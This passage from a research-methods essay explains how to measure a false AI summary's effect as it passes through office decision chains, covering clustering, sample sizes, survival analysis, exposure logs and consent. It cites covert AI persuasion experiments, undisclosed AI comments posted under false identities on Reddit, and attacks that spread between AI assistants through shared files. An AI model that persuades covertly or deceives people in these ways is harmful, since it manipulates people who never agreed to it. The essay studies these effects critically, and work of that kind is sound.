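Ten deciders who read the same memo don't provide ten independent results. If the memo is unusually persuasive, all ten will tend to lean the same way. This is called *clustering*, and researchers correct for it by multiplying the number of participants by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of deciders per memo and *ρ* is the share of the variation in their decisions that comes from differences between memos. With ten deciders per memo and *ρ* at 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many deciders.

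Adding readers to the same memos eventually stops helping. With fifty memos per arm and the same *ρ*, even thousands of deciders would provide no more information than 500 independent ones (50 / 0.1). The study therefore needs many analysts as well as many deciders. Brinkmann and colleagues' 2025 study had 1,155 participants but only 30 separate populations. This is partly why the 229-point advantage in the last generation had a plausible range of 72 to 407 points.

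Successive versions of a message are also related. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a telephone game in which AI agents passed each text along 15 times. The researchers used a *mixed-effects model*, which accounts for some chains being consistently more accurate than others, instead of treating each message as a separate result.

*Spillover* happens when people in one arm affect people in another. An analyst with the accurate summary might hear about the supposed recommendation from a colleague. If one in five deciders in the comparison arm heard the false claim this way, and it affected them as much as it affected those in the other arm, the measured effect would shrink by a fifth. The study would then need about 56% more people to detect it.

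Researchers can reduce spillover by assigning whole offices to one arm, though this makes the clusters larger. They can also measure spillover. Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. If feedback to one reviewer affected the others, the unselected reviews in the half group should differ from the reviews in the group with no feedback. A county could divide its offices in the same way.

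### How many people it takes

A common rule for comparing two equal groups is

*n* per arm ≈ 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

The table starts from the 0.36 SD effect that Velez and colleagues measured after one openly persuasive conversation. It compares the illustrative assumption that 30% of an effect survives each hop with a more generous 60%.

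| Hop | Effect if 30% survives | People per arm | People per arm after clustering (× 1.9) | Effect if 60% survives | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 SD | 124 | 124 | 0.36 SD | 124 |
| 2 | 0.108 SD | 1,372 | 2,607 | 0.216 SD | 343 |
| 3 | 0.0324 SD | 15,242 | 28,960 | 0.130 SD | 953 |

Hop one needs no correction, because each analyst reads the summary separately. The corrected figure for hop three is probably too low, since many of the engineers' instructions would trace back to the same analyst. Each extra hop multiplies the required sample size by about eleven if retention is 30%, but by less than three if it is 60%. It would therefore be worth measuring retention in a small pilot before recruiting 30,000 people.

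Asking people's opinions beforehand can reduce the number of participants needed. With 2,566 people, Velez and colleagues estimated the covert effect with a standard error of 0.018 SD. A simple comparison of groups that size would give about 0.040 SD, and matching their precision that way would take nearly five times as many people. They probably achieved it by using participants' earlier answers. This works only if earlier opinions predict later ones, so it would not help with an invented bridge, which deciders have no earlier opinion of.

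A study that finds no effect at hop three may simply have been too small. With 500 people per arm, it would have about an 8% chance of detecting an effect of 0.0324 SD. Any significant estimate would have to be at least 0.12 SD, nearly four times the true effect. Researchers who find no effect should therefore report the largest effect that their data can't rule out, since a tiny effect on each person can add up to a large total.

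That range can be wide even in a large study such as the ICLR experiment, which covered about 11,500 papers. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. A rough calculation puts the true difference between −0.3 and +3.3 percentage points. The feedback may have had no effect on acceptance, or it may have changed the outcome for a few hundred papers.

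An easier approach is to test each link separately. Suppose the faulty summary raises the share of memos containing the false sentence from 2% to 42%. In a separate experiment, adding that sentence to a memo makes deciders 20 percentage points more likely to close the bridge. Multiplying the 40-point increase by the 20-point effect gives an estimated overall effect of 8 percentage points (0.40 × 20). But this assumes that the sentence has the same effect in every memo, and it misses any slant that memos pick up from the summary in other ways.

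### Survival analysis for hop counts

For a claim that is either present or absent, researchers can also count how many hops it survives. Some chains end because the claim disappears, and others end because nobody is left to tell. Treating both as failures makes claims look less durable than they are.

*Survival analysis* deals with this problem. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends before all its patients have died. For each hop, the method takes only the chains that had a next reader and calculates the share that passed the claim on. It then multiplies these shares together. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented chains.

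| Passage | Chains at the start | Nobody left to tell | Had a next reader | Passed the claim on | Share of all chains still going | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 to 2 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 63 | 63% | 70% |
| Hop 2 to 3 | 63 | 13 | 50 | 35 | 35% | 49% |
| Hop 3 to 4 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 14 | 14% | 34% |

At every hop in this example, 70% of the people who had somebody to tell passed the claim on. The office was running out of people who hadn't seen the claim, so in the uncorrected figures it appears to die out faster and faster.

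*Share-Borne AI Virus* used a version of this method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, for attacks that spread through shared files. The researchers treated a chain as cut off if it had already reached every assistant, or if the simulation ended within three time steps of its latest hop. Of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 65 counted as cut off. After correcting for this, they estimated that 85% of that model's chains would still be going at hop seven. Chains with GPT-5.6 Luna mostly ended with time remaining, and each hop had a 71% chance of leading to another.

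The correction assumes that chains that run out of readers are otherwise like the rest, which may be wrong because the catchiest claims run out of readers soonest. The correction also estimates how far a claim would go if readers were unlimited. If the county has only five officials who deal with bridges, the uncorrected figures are a better guide to how many of them will hear the claim.

The method doesn't suit a slant, which may weaken gradually without ever disappearing. To track a slant, researchers would need to measure the average shift in opinion at each hop.

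### Exposure logs and text searches

To find out which route an influence took, researchers need an *exposure log*, a record of who saw what and when. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* logged each post's author and receiver, how it arrived and which discussion it belonged to, so the researchers could tell direct posts from relayed ones. In each round, agents responded to a fixed copy of the network, so what they saw always came before the change of opinion being studied.

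In an office, a similar log could record which version of each document people opened and what they copied into their own documents. It would be incomplete because it wouldn't record conversations, and it could include files that people opened but didn't read.

Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a log if they compare people who saw a claim with people who didn't. In the eight-week experiment, users who talked more about work and money gave the assistant more chances to argue about basic income, and they may have had different views to begin with. Velez and colleagues therefore compared everyone by the group they had been randomly assigned to. Being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving an argument by 51 percentage points. They divided the group's average shift, 0.034 SD, by 0.51 to estimate a shift of about 0.07 SD for people who received an argument because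 of their group.

That calculation assumes that the covert instruction affected people only through those arguments. In the two-stage experiment, dividing by the share of memos that contained the false sentence would give a wrong estimate if the summary also changed the tone of memos that left the sentence out.

Searching text for repeated claims has the same weakness. In the Taiwan recall experiment, verdicts shifted almost as much when the written reasons repeated none of the planted claims (0.147, compared with 0.171 overall). A better test is to have people rate how strongly each memo favours closure, without knowing which arm it came from, and then compare the average ratings for each arm. The difference could reveal a slant even though no single memo would look suspicious.

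### Claims that such measurements can't support

A measurement can show an effect that isn't there. *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) shows how this can happen in an audit of experiments on groups of AI agents. Liu measures how unevenly agents' answers are spread across a set of categories, then divides the value for communicating agents by the value for an isolated group. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

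In one simulation, the average ratio was 1.40 for agents working with images and 0.84 for agents working with text. The higher ratio for images came from code in the simulator that added noise and bias to answers about images, rather than from images strengthening the agents' influence on each other. When Liu switched that code off and kept everything else the same, the ratio for images fell to 0.87 and the ratio for text did not change.

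Other results in the audit failed for simpler reasons. One ratio appeared to jump to 3.3 with five repetitions, but it was about 1 with 15 repetitions and tighter controls. Estimates of the effect of memory ranged from 0 to 15, depending on which version of the baseline the experiment used. Another claim had no baseline.

Liu later obtained a ratio of 1.72 when GPT-4o-mini looked at real images, and interprets this as evidence that images do increase the coupling between agents. That conclusion is too strong, because the test had no isolated agents looking at the same images. In the simulation, isolated agents scored about 1.5 with the image code switched on, so images may only change what each agent answers. The "communication" was also a formula that moved each agent's answers 30% of the way towards the group average, so it can't show how agents respond to each other's arguments.

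The two-stage experiment could produce similar errors. Including two identical comparison arms would help detect them, because those arms should show no effect. In Velez and colleagues' study, two groups used the same ordinary assistant until the final survey, and the groups' views differed by only 0.009 SD. Even a reliable effect at hop two would show only that the summary changed decisions, not that the model had any aim or that the same summary would have the same effect in an office with different habits.

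### Simulated people and real ones

Language models could play the analysts and deciders, which would make 15,242 participants per arm affordable. But a larger sample of models gives a more precise estimate of how models behave, which may differ from how people behave. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* did not check its results against data on human persuasion. Gausen similarly argues that automated tests can detect a persuasive argument but not its effect on someone with particular beliefs in a particular situation.

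The instructions given to simulated people can also create the result. To test this, *The PIMMUR Principles* reran the telephone game with three sets of instructions, one of which removed every direction about accuracy and just told the agents to relay the message. Anyone who simulates the footbridge experiment should vary the instructions too, since an agent told to be a "busy analyst" may skip the file because the instruction implies it should.

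Researchers can still use simulations to prepare an experiment, by finding confusing questions, testing the analysis and choosing which versions of a summary to try on people. If a real chain includes an AI assistant, they can use the same assistant in the experiment. But they need human participants to study what a person would believe, repeat or do. Paid volunteers are an imperfect substitute for officials, who may be more careful because they have to answer for their decisions, or less careful because they have many other memos to read.

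### People who never agreed to take part

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. Some accounts used false identities, including that of a rape victim. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. After widespread criticism, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

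The moderators could at least tell the forum's users what had happened. A multi-hop experiment in a real county could affect residents who find their bridge closed, and the researchers might never learn who those residents were. The first reader's consent doesn't cover the people further along the chain. Participants in the eight-week experiment knew they might encounter persuasive information, but the people they repeated arguments to had no such warning.

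The ICLR experiment reduced the risk in other ways. Reviewers knew the feedback came from an AI and could ignore it, and the conference did not use it in acceptance decisions. Automated tests also screened each piece of feedback before the reviewer saw it. An ethics board judged the study low risk. Giving reviewers false claims about real papers would be much harder to justify.

The two-stage experiment can avoid most of these problems by using invented bridges and recruiting participants at every hop. The researchers can tell everyone in advance that some documents may contain errors or come from an AI, without identifying which. Brinkmann and colleagues similarly told players in 2025 that some of the other players might be machines. Afterwards, the researchers should tell the deciders as well as the analysts which claims were false, especially in the arm that presents an AI's summary as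 a colleague's.

In a real organisation, it would be safer to randomly assign a safeguard than an error. A county could require a randomly chosen half of its offices to give a page reference for every recommendation while the others carried on as usual, so no office would be less protected than before. If directors in the offices with page references closed fewer safe bridges, the difference would suggest how much unsupported claims had been affecting decisions, though some of it might come from analysts reading the files more carefully.
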